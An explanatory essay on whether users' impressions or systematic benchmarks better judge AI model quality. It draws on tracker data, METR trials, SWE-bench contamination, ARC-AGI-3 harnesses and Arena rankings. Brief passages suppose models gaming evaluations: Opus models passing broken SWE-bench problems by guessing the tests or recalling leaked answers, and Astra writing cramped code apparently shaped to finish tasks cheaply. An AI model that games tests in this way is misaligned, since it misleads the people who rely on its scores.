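Researchers could settle much of that dispute because OpenAI kept both dated versions available. They can rarely do this when users complain that a service changed from one day to the next. One user wrote that GPT-6 Astra "was insane until Monday", but that something happened on Tuesday and it now felt like Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The suspicion was not absurd, since someone at OpenAI had said the company was "pulling all the levers possible" to cope with demand. But nobody outside OpenAI can go back and test Monday's service, and the user posted no prompts or answers to compare.

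The same complaint could arise even if OpenAI had changed nothing. Suppose a model always completes 70% of a user's tasks, and each user gives it ten tasks a week. In the first week, about 15% of users will get nine or ten successes, and these are the people most likely to praise the model. In the second week, 87% of them will get fewer successes than in the first, just by chance. About as many users start with five successes or fewer, and most of them will see an improvement, but people seldom complain about that.

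Tasks also tend to get harder. Users who have early success give the model bigger jobs, and someone noted in a discussion under a comment by turnsout that even "the same task" is harder in a program that has grown for another month. Mistakes can also take time to appear. Another Astra user thought the model had got worse on the Tuesday, then realised he had spent the day dealing with errors it had made earlier. And a user who has got used to the model may be less impressed by the same answers.

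### Running the same test every day

Running the same test every day can separate these causes. The tasks never get harder, and a program scores them by the same standard each time. Chance still affects the score, but less as the number of runs grows. If the score falls by more than chance would explain, something in the service has probably changed.

Marginlab, a public tracker, runs 50 software tasks a day from SWE-bench Pro directly in Claude Code. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the pass rate has to move by about 13.8 points for a single day's result to count as a significant change, 4.8 points for a week's results, and 2.3 points for four weeks'. A co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day instead. Running 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, so the recommended runs would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

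A tracker of this size would have missed several of the faults that Anthropic confirmed. The request for short replies was in place for four days, enough time for about 200 runs, which is too few to detect a 3% drop. If 0.8% of a tracker's runs had hit the first fault of 2025 and all of those had failed, the pass rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. A test that never leaves a session idle would not have triggered the lost reasoning, no matter how often it ran. A test that used the API would have missed all three of the changes that Anthropic described in April 2026, so it matters that Marginlab uses the same program as the people who complain.

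Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports both a real improvement and a possible decline. Claude Code's usual pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to 65% with Opus 4.7 and stayed there for a month, then fell to about 52% in the latest week. Codex stayed between 54% and 58% through three versions of its model.

Brown considers the fall statistically significant, but a tracker that checks every day at the usual 5% level should produce about five false alarms in 95 days. Brown also sells a service that makes it easy to switch between companies' models, and so benefits if readers worry about sudden declines. A fall that lasted several more weeks would be much harder to explain by chance. Even then, the pass rate alone could not show whether the cause was a server, a system prompt or a new default.

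## The case for trusting direct use

A tracker like Brown's can show that a coding program solves fewer standard software problems than it did last month, but not whether the model has got worse for a novelist or a tax adviser. Many people who use models every day therefore trust their own trials more than any published score. They think the best way to find out how well a model does their work is to try it on that work.

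Ethan Mollick compares choosing a model to hiring. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, from his newsletter One Useful Thing, he accepts that benchmarks, taken together, track some underlying ability. But he argues that the few robust ones cover mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, so there is very little to guide people who want help with writing or business advice. It is also often unclear what a question measures. MMLU-Pro, a popular test of knowledge, includes a question about the average cranial capacity of *Homo erectus*, and Mollick has no idea what a correct answer shows about a model. He argues that a company would not appoint a vice-president on exam results alone, and should interview a model that will advise hundreds of its staff.

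An interview can show how models differ on questions that have no right answer. Mollick described a company that would deliver guacamole by drone and asked several models to rate its prospects from 1 to 10, ten times each. He would have given it 2 at most. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they varied widely between models. Grok and Microsoft Copilot rated the idea favourably, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower scores. Someone who switched from one of these models to another would get noticeably bolder or more cautious advice, and could not have learned that from a coding score.

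### What people test and how they judge it

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media about how they test models informally. Almost all were AI specialists or had another technical background. 82% of the volunteers had tested a model informally, and 86% of those who answered the question had come across a model that felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested.

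The 86% includes anyone who had encountered even one such model. Respondents also rated how closely their impressions matched published results in general, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very closely). Half chose 5 or 6, and fewer than a quarter chose 2 or 3. So most of these users saw benchmarks as a rough guide that is sometimes badly wrong.

When testing a model, 74% of respondents try tasks from their own work and 65% compare the outputs of different models. Only 39% run the same prompt more than once, although a model can give a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Nearly everyone (92%) judges answers by correctness, but 59% also look for clarity and 41% for how well an answer fits the way they work. Fit was also the quality that most people (61%) thought benchmarks measure badly.

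Itzhak and colleagues then collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. They used two language models, which they had chosen by informal testing, to find each passage in which a reviewer tried a particular task and gave a subjective verdict, and they checked the results by hand. They selected the 40 comparisons for variety, so the collection shows what kinds of test people run but not how common each kind is.

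The definition drawn from the survey and the comparisons has two parts. In an informal test, people choose both what to ask and how to judge the answer. They decide on the kind of task, how much background to give and how much to leave vague on purpose. They judge the answer on whether it is correct, but also on whether it is tiring to read, whether its tone suits them and whether the model kept failing to follow instructions.

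### One set of problems, four kinds of user

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether these choices affect which model wins, using 100 short programming problems from the MBPP+ benchmark. They invented four users, each with a short description and a set of priorities. One, a beginner, is a student who uses Python mainly for statistics courses and wants clear, well-explained code.

GPT-5.1 rewrote each problem as each of these users might have asked it, without changing the task. Two models then answered, and AI judges compared the answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise the judges chose based on seven qualities, such as clarity and tone, weighted by the user's priorities. As a control, the researchers also paraphrased the problems without adding anything about the user.

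The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o.

| Wording of the problem | Beginner | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 8% | 19% | 70% | 95% |
| Rewritten for the user | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |

Across the top row, only the way the judges assess the answers changes. On the same problems in the same words, GPT-5.1 wins 9% of the time for the beginner and 88% for the advanced developer. Down the beginner's column, the question changes while the priorities stay the same. GPT-5.1 goes from losing almost every comparison to winning almost every one, and the neutral paraphrases show that new wording alone does not cause this.

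Both models passed the tests on roughly nine in ten of the original problems, so the benchmark's scoring would have shown little difference, and the judges were mostly comparing two correct answers. Itzhak and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.1 tends to give a short solution unless the prompt asks for more, while a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, explains at length like a tutor. If GPT-4o also explains more by default, that would account for the beginner's figures, because a beginner would prefer GPT-4o after pasting in a bare problem and GPT-5.1 after asking for an explanation.

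The effect did not appear in every comparison. The larger of two Qwen3 models won 54% of the time for the beginner with all three kinds of wording.

GPT-5.1 wrote the prompts on which it did so well, and it was also one of the judges. Leaving out its votes changed the comparison with GPT-4o little. GPT-5.1's figures for the beginner became 14% with the original wording and 93% with the rewritten prompts. The comparison with GPT-OSS-20B was less robust. The beginner's figure rose from 3% to 77%, but only from 4% to 40% when Qwen3 wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 was not a judge.

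A larger problem is that no real user's preference changed in this experiment. To check the AI judges, six graduate students compared 32 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. On the original problems, two students agreed 94% of the time, and a student agreed with an AI judge 89% of the time. On the rewritten problems, those figures fell to 40% and 50%. The students had only eight such pairs to judge, found the work exhausting and admitted to skimming the longest answers. Itzhak and colleagues call this part of the check inconclusive, but the 94% in the table depends on it.

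Someone who trusts direct use could reply that the students were judging for people whose needs they did not share, and that only a real beginner knows which explanation helps. But the low agreement could equally mean that the AI judges were rewarding something people don't care about. The experiment also covers only four invented users, each asking a single programming question with no follow-up. It is strong evidence that a benchmark's wording can favour one model, but weaker evidence that real users would reverse their verdicts as sharply.

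### Worn-out tests and leaked answers

Even people whose work closely resembles a benchmark have reasons to doubt its scores. One is saturation, which is the ceiling effect applied to a whole test. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to the highest level reached and statistics can no longer separate them. They measured this in 60 benchmarks with the index

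exp(−(*s*₁ − *s*₅)² / *SE*²)

where *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and *SE* is the uncertainty in the difference between them. An index close to 1 means that the top five are practically tied. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and older ones more often than newer ones.

The figure of nearly half depends heavily on how the paper estimated uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, it treated a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22, the square root of 500. Suppose the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best 87%. The saturation index is then 0.91, which the paper classes as very high. Counting all 500 questions lowers the index to 0.11, which is classed as low. When the paper made this change to its own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, out of five, although their order from most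 to least saturated hardly changed. The finding that tests wear out with age is therefore more secure than the exact share that have worn out.

Keeping the questions secret did not seem to prevent saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so that comparison is weak.

Leaked answers are another problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software, and the fixes are public too, so they can end up in a model's training data. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes having GPT-5 question three other models about the test. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so after seeing only a task's ID, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

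OpenAI also had experienced engineers check 138 of the problems that its model o3 often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had serious faults. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated. Some tests required a function to have a particular name that the problem never mentioned.

If no model could solve those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, so each must have passed at least 20 of the faulty problems. They may have guessed what the tests checked for, or the answers may have been in their training data. Either way, Opus 4.8's extra point is poor evidence that it is better at fixing software.

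OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, and later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the newer test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. Some reject correct solutions, while others accept incomplete ones. This matters less for daily trackers such as Marginlab's, since the broken tasks are the same each day, than for someone who uses the score to decide how much real work to give a model.

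### Training for the test

The programmer Sean Goedecke argues in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* that an AI company's share price depends partly on its benchmark scores, so he expects companies to train on material very like the tests, even if they avoid the tests themselves. He is also fairly confident that no large company will release a model until it can point to some tests on which the model beats its rivals. Users therefore learn little from the strong scores that come with every release.

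Goedecke offers this as a judgement about incentives and does not measure its effect. In related evidence, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly involve programming and mathematics. The companies have deliberately tried to improve their models in both fields, which are easy to train on because a program can check the answers.

None of this has to involve cheating. If a company trains a model heavily on programming, the model may become better at programming in general, and programmers will benefit. But reports of the model's progress can mislead people who use it for other work. When a teacher reads that a model has made its largest gain in a year, that gain may be in code and proofs, and the teacher could find out more by asking the model for a lesson plan.

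### Code that passes but nobody wants

Most coding benchmarks only check whether a program works. People who maintain software also have to read the code, change it later and make sure it doesn't break something else. METR (2026) measured how much this matters by asking four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 fixes written by AI models for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

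METR also gave the reviewers 47 corrections by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these, which shows that even experts judging their own software are inconsistent. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. After that adjustment, the reviewers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI corrections that passed the automatic tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

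The results for individual models show how a user and a benchmark could rank the same releases differently. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of corrections that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but the number the reviewers would also accept hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more than Opus 4, but its code was better. A maintainer who tried all three might well have found the first upgrade disappointing and the second impressive. GPT-5 passed 61, almost as many as Sonnet 4.5, but its code was substantially worse. With only 95 problems, chance may explain part of these differences.

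METR warns against drawing strong conclusions from the gap. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, and objects only to assuming that a model that scores 60% will resolve 60% of real problems.

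Armin Ronacher (2026), in *Astra for Coding*, made a similar complaint about a much newer model. He called GPT-6 Astra "absolutely impressive" and praised its handling of images and its help in figuring out how his robot vacuum works. But he did not know how to use it for serious software engineering. Over a weekend he let it run a "software factory", directing copies of itself to build a new version of the Python language. After 35 hours it had added 75,000 lines of code, for about $1,200 at API prices, and Ronacher found nothing of value in them. The code was full of unexplained numbers and crammed several commands onto one line. By the end, the model was giving its tasks names like "8b2c2b3".

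Ronacher suspects that training rewards models for finishing long tasks with as few tokens as possible and seldom penalises code that people can't read. Two of Astra's tests for the project used 10% fewer tokens in their cramped form than they would have with normal spacing. He compares the result to *neijuan*, a Chinese term for competition that demands more and more effort without producing more. Astra and Anthropic's Fable cost far more than earlier models, and he did not feel his results had improved to match.

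The weekend run was an extreme test, and Ronacher admits giving a model such an open-ended instruction was stupid. But he saw the same habits in his ordinary work with Astra, and earlier models had left him with imperfect software he could still follow. He also thinks Astra may suit lawyers, mathematicians and 3D artists better than it suits him. His experience is therefore compatible with Astra's high scores. He needed code he could review and trust, which a count of finished tasks does not measure.

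### How long a fair trial takes

Someone can trust direct use while doubting impressions formed in the first few hours. Goedecke has little faith in quick informal tests. Trick questions used to expose weak models, but current models answer the obvious puzzles, and some strong models still fail particular tricks for no clear reason. Drawings such as Willison's pelican have become hard to rank. If one model puts the bird's feet on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, it isn't obvious which drawing is better. Goedecke thinks some people may be able to sense a model's ability from its manner, but that people could very easily fool themselves.

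Goedecke recommends that users give the model a problem while working on it themselves. If the model fails, they lose little, and if it succeeds, it may catch something they missed. The method is slow because users have to do the work themselves to tell whether the model's solution is any good. After the launch of GPT-5, Goedecke took about three months to conclude that its coding version, GPT-5-Codex, was the model he preferred. It was slower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but solved more of his hard problems.

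If he is right, most verdicts that users post within hours of a release are close to worthless, including the favourable ones. His argument is a reason to trust a programmer who has used a model for a month, but it gives very little reason to trust one who has tried six prompts.

Goedecke also sees a limit that more time may not remove. People can easily tell when a model is less capable than they are, because they can see it getting confused. Once it is better than they are at something, further progress becomes hard to see. He compares this to playing a chess computer. Suppose someone with a rating of 1,200 plays a program rated 1,800 and then one rated 3,600. By the rating formula used for blind comparisons, the player should win about 3% of games against the first and about one in a million against the second. The player has a 73% chance of losing ten games in a row to the weaker program,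 so the two programs would probably look the same.

The comparison applies best to work that users must understand in order to judge, such as a legal argument or a research plan. It applies less well to debugging, because a programmer can see that a program has stopped crashing even without understanding how the model found the bug.

### Personal tests for personal decisions

The usual objection to informal tests, which Mollick himself raises, is that they are idiosyncratic. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, a better prompt might have changed the result, and the tester relies on feelings. Another person with other prompts could reach the opposite conclusion, as the invented beginner and advanced developer did.

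Defenders of direct use reply that someone choosing a model for their own work doesn't need a result that holds for everyone. A translator who works from Finnish doesn't need an average score on Python problems and olympiad proofs. If the model that wins most comparisons translates Finnish contracts worse than another model, the translator should choose the other model.

The strength of this reply depends on how unusual the user's work is and how many tasks they try. In the earlier example, a new model gained 10 tasks in every 100 and lost 5, an improvement of 5 points. Someone who tries both models on ten of their own tasks will estimate the improvement with a typical error of about 12 points. A large benchmark has a much smaller random error, but it measures the improvement on other tasks. Ten personal tasks are therefore the better guide only if the improvement on the user's own work differs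 from the benchmark's by more than about 12 points. With 100 tasks, the typical error falls to about 4 points, and even someone whose work is fairly ordinary may do better to rely on their own results.

The calculation assumes that users judge every answer accurately and choose their tasks fairly. It also applies only to choosing which model to use. Someone who posts on a forum that a release is a huge regression is also making a claim about other people's work, and their own tasks can't support that claim, however carefully they judged the answers.

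Mollick thinks that informal tests can be enough for an individual, but that an organisation choosing a model for hundreds of employees should write realistic tasks from its own work, run them several times and have experts assess the answers. His template is GDPval, a test for which OpenAI had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks that take an expert four to seven hours. Other experts then spent more than an hour grading each question, without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced the answers.

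## The case for trusting systematic measurement

People who favour systematic measurement think individuals need the safeguards that Mollick recommends for organisations, because someone judging a new model alone usually has none of them. They also think a user should trust a well-run test over their own impression when the two conflict and the test covers the same kind of work.

### Why a repeatable test

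In a systematic measurement, the tester chooses the tasks before seeing any answers and gives every model the same ones. Users who compare models from memory rarely do this. They tried the old model on last month's work and the new one on this week's, and they probably remember best the failures that wasted an afternoon.

A good test also needs many trials. Take again a new model that gains 10 tasks in every 100 and loses 5. A tester has to give both models about 460 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that the new one is better, at the usual 5% significance level. Few users try that many in the first week, and hardly any record the results.

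Testers can also estimate how far a score might be off, which nobody can do for an impression that a model feels smarter. Artificial Analysis runs the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times each. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, and Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 39.9%. With so few tasks, each score has a typical error of roughly 3.5 to 6 points, depending on how often the three runs of a task agree. Astra's lead over Sol is therefore fairly secure, but its lead over Fable 5.1 could easily be luck.

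Finally, the conditions have to be the same for every model. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide for people who read launch announcements, describes a score as the output of a function:

score = *f*(model, settings, harness, scoring)

Its author would bet that small changes to each of these would completely rearrange the top five on most benchmarks. Scoring alone can make a large difference. Suppose a model gets five attempts at each task and has an 80% chance of getting it right on each attempt. It will pass 99.97% of such tasks if one success is enough, but only 33% if all five attempts have to succeed.

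The scores in launch claims can depend on how many attempts a model gets at each task. Latent Space reports a score of 99.2% for Astra on SRE-Bench, where a task counted as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. If all the tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeded on 70% of single attempts would get the same score.

An impression also depends on the model, the settings, the harness and the standard of judgement. A tester can record these and keep them fixed, but most users don't know what effort setting they were using a few days ago.

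Mowshowitz thinks relying on only a few benchmarks can also mislead. When Opus 4.8 came out, he wrote that people "draw global conclusions from local data". He instead looks for patterns across many reports and dozens of scores from many sources.

Collecting more reports does not remove the bias in who posts. In the earlier example, 48% of users who tried ten tasks saw a net gain and 19% saw a net loss. If the disappointed users are three times as likely to post, complaints will outnumber praise by 57 to 48, even though the new model is better. Mowshowitz therefore says that interpreting reactions also requires calibration. Someone who knows that every release attracts about this many complaints will be alarmed only when there are many more.

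### METR's trial of experienced programmers

The best evidence that people misjudge what AI does for them comes from a randomised trial in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

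The programmers listed jobs that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each job. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

| | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
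|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| The programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, and the programmers believed it had taken about 80. The slowdown has a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the speed-up they reported.

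The programmers had a fair idea of which jobs would be long, since their forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They went wrong in comparing how long a job took with AI to how long it would have taken without it, which a programmer who has just finished the job never sees.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

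Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the programmers already knew them. They warned that AI might well speed up people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The trial also compared AI with no AI, whereas users arguing about a release are comparing two models. Their comparison is easier in one way, because they can often give both models the same prompt. But two successive releases usually differ less than having AI differs from not having it, and the programmers got the direction of that larger difference wrong.

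### What has changed since the trial

AI probably no longer slows down the programmers METR studied. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. This time the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both margins of error include no effect. For the original group, the range is from 38% less time to 9% more.

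METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the one it measured. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part.

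*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and the programmers. A calculation that deliberately favoured high values to allow for the missing work gave an overall speed-up of 20%.

These results update the measured effect of AI, but the 2025 trial remains the main evidence for the finding that people misjudge that effect. In a later survey, METR (2026) said it knew of no other study that had compared workers' estimates with a field experiment using the same people and the same measure. The finding therefore depends on 16 programmers using tools that are now well out of date.

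The survey gives some reason to think that people still overestimate how much AI helps them. METR asked 349 technical workers about using AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Both answers could be accurate. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but might not have bothered to make it without AI.

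METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that they knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates to be more realistic, though they may have lowered them too far. METR also examined the seven people who had given at least two estimates of tenfold value or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

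A newer experiment tests more directly whether one model is better than another. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours of working time to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone used AI on an assigned task, participants could not keep the work best suited to AI out of the study. But this was a pilot with a single task, and the gain may not carry over to other work, such as writing reports.

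### Two scores for Astra on the same puzzles

Measurements can differ as much as users' opinions do. Astra launched in September 2026 with two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. A model gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends partly on how many moves it needs compared with people.

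ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other, called the "provider adapter", used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Effort setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
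|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness mattered more than the effort setting. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. More effort also made the runs cheaper in most cases, because Astra solved the games in fewer moves.

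ARC Prize argues that the standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same conditions, and that the adapter shows how well Astra does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

Many reports compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9%, from a non-standard harness, against Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is eight times Sol's score rather than nearly thirteen times.

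The adapter's features also help other models. OpenAI reports that two settings, one that retains reasoning and one that condenses conversations, raised Sol's score on the public version of the test from 13.3% to 38.3%. ChatGPT and Codex already use both settings. Results with the adapter may therefore better show what Astra can do for people who use those products, but a fair test of their upgrade would compare Astra with Sol in the same adapter.

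Companies' launch figures need extra caution. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five of its figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics test went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. That may well be true, but a company that knows this could publish a margin of error with its scores.

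### A record on one index and a tie on another

Astra set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on launch day it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, level with Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. Latent Space reports that Astra improved at avoiding false answers and at long office projects, but got slightly worse at banking support, scientific programming and reading long documents. It also lost about 80 rating points on GDPval-AA, the blind comparison of professional work.

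The tie did not last. Artificial Analysis released a harder version of the index the next day, and another soon after. By 9 September, Astra had 53 points, level with Fable 5.1 and six ahead of Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). All three models' scores had fallen because the tests were harder, so a user who compared Astra's 53 with its launch-day 61 would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

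Artificial Analysis publishes the weight of each test, so readers can work out roughly where the six-point lead comes from. The last column below shows the difference between the two models' scores on each test, multiplied by that test's weight.

| Test | Weight | Astra's gain over Sol | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding false answers to factual questions | 5% | 41 points | +2.1 |
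| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks) | 10% | 19.2 points | +1.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 5% | about 8.5 points | +0.4 |
| Getting factual questions right | 10% | 4 points | +0.4 |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 10% | 4 points | +0.4 |

These five rows account for about 5.2 of the 6 points, and the remaining tests roughly cancel out. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA were new to the latest version of the index. If Artificial Analysis had left out the score for avoiding false answers, Astra's lead would have been about 4 points. A programmer who never asks the model for obscure facts would have little reason to include that score.

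Some programmers suspected that Artificial Analysis had changed the index because a tie with Sol looked silly. The company says it brought forward changes it had already planned and that each was justified on its own merits. It also says more of the tests now have private questions or answers, which makes them harder to game. Both accounts could be partly true. Choosing new tests after seeing how a prominent model did on the old ones is poor practice, even if the new tests are better.

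The two indices also combine scores differently. Artificial Analysis gives each of its 11 tests a fixed weight, and coding and agentic tasks together make up half of the total. Epoch AI uses a statistical model without fixed weights, in which a test that nearly every model passes does little to separate the best ones.

Neither index can settle how much effort and cost should count. Astra and Fable 5.1 tie at 53, but the average task costs $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1. On the GDPval tasks, Astra took an average of 24 steps and Sol took 45, so Astra's lower rating there may come from doing less work on each task.

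Defenders of measurement can accept all of this and still point out that the evaluators published their harnesses, settings and weights, so outsiders could find out why the scores conflicted. Armin Ronacher found Astra's code unreadable and another programmer thought it was excellent, but nobody could find out why they disagreed without their prompts and the code. The weights are still a judgement about which work matters, though, and no number of trials can show that terminal commands deserve 10% of the total.

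### Arena and the votes of strangers

Arena, a public website, combines some advantages of direct use and measurement. As AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026) explains, users type any prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for one before learning the models' names. Peter Gostev, who works at Arena, reported more than 5.5 million votes on text answers since 2023. Users choose the tasks and how to judge the answers, as in an informal test, but the models' names can't influence their votes, and the result doesn't depend on one person.

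Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from match results. It finds the ratings that make the actual votes most likely, using the formula given earlier for blind comparisons. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, so A should be rated about 140 points above C and beat it in 69% of votes. With 1,000 votes between two closely matched models, the typical error in the gap is about 11 points.

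Arena's rating method assumes that one scale fits everyone. If programmers prefer model A and novelists prefer model C, the ratings will reflect how many programmers and novelists happened to vote. Many prompts are also too easy to reveal differences between good models. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* gives the example "what do you know about real estate". Arena also tests models with a generic system prompt, so the ratings don't show how well ChatGPT or the Claude app works as a product.

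Voters may also reward an answer for looking thorough. To separate this from its content, Arena can add terms for style to the formula:

log-odds that A wins = (rating of A − rating of B) + *γ* × (difference in style)

Here the ratings are on a natural-logarithm scale, and *γ* measures how much voters favour a feature such as length, headings or lists. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang of Arena found that length had the largest effect of the features they tested. Some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell in the rankings after the correction for these features.

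Correcting the ranking for length and formatting can remove differences that matter to users. Some longer answers are better because they explain more, which a beginner learning to program may want, and some people prefer clear headings. The corrected ranking is more useful to people who care mainly about content, and the uncorrected one to people who share the tastes of Arena's voters.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised a more serious criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They reported that a few large developers could privately test many versions of a model on Arena and then release the one that did best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's votes, which could help them train models to please its voters.

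Arena replied that it had publicly announced its policy on private testing, that all developers could test models privately, and that the leaderboard showed scores only for released models. It also disputed some of the paper's figures.

The reply answers part of the criticism. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and luck gives each rating a typical error of 10 points. The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. If Arena rates the released version on new votes alone, this upward bias disappears. But the versions will also differ in manner, and the company can choose the one that Arena's voters like best. That version would keep its advantage in new votes, although the advantage might be worth little to someone using the model for a month. According to TNW, critics also accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version that differed from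 the public one.

Arena also lets users mark both answers as bad, so its votes can show whether users are satisfied, which a ranking can't. In contests between the top 25 models, Gostev found that users chose that option in about 17% to 20% of votes before reasoning models appeared, 12% after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 9% more recently. In expert software work, the share fell from 23.5% in spring 2024 to 13% in early 2026, and it fell less in medicine, finance and law.

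The true improvement may be larger than these figures suggest, because people now bring harder requests. Arena's users choose the tasks, so its prompts change over time. This helps keep the test from becoming too easy, as fixed benchmarks do, but it also makes a fall in dissatisfaction hard to interpret on its own.

### A benchmark made of paid jobs

The Remote Labor Index addresses the complaint that benchmarks don't resemble real work by using projects that freelancers had completed for pay (Mazeika et al., *Remote Labor Index*, October 2025). Human judges compare the AI's finished work with a professional's, according to Human Progress. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and good enough for a paying client to accept.

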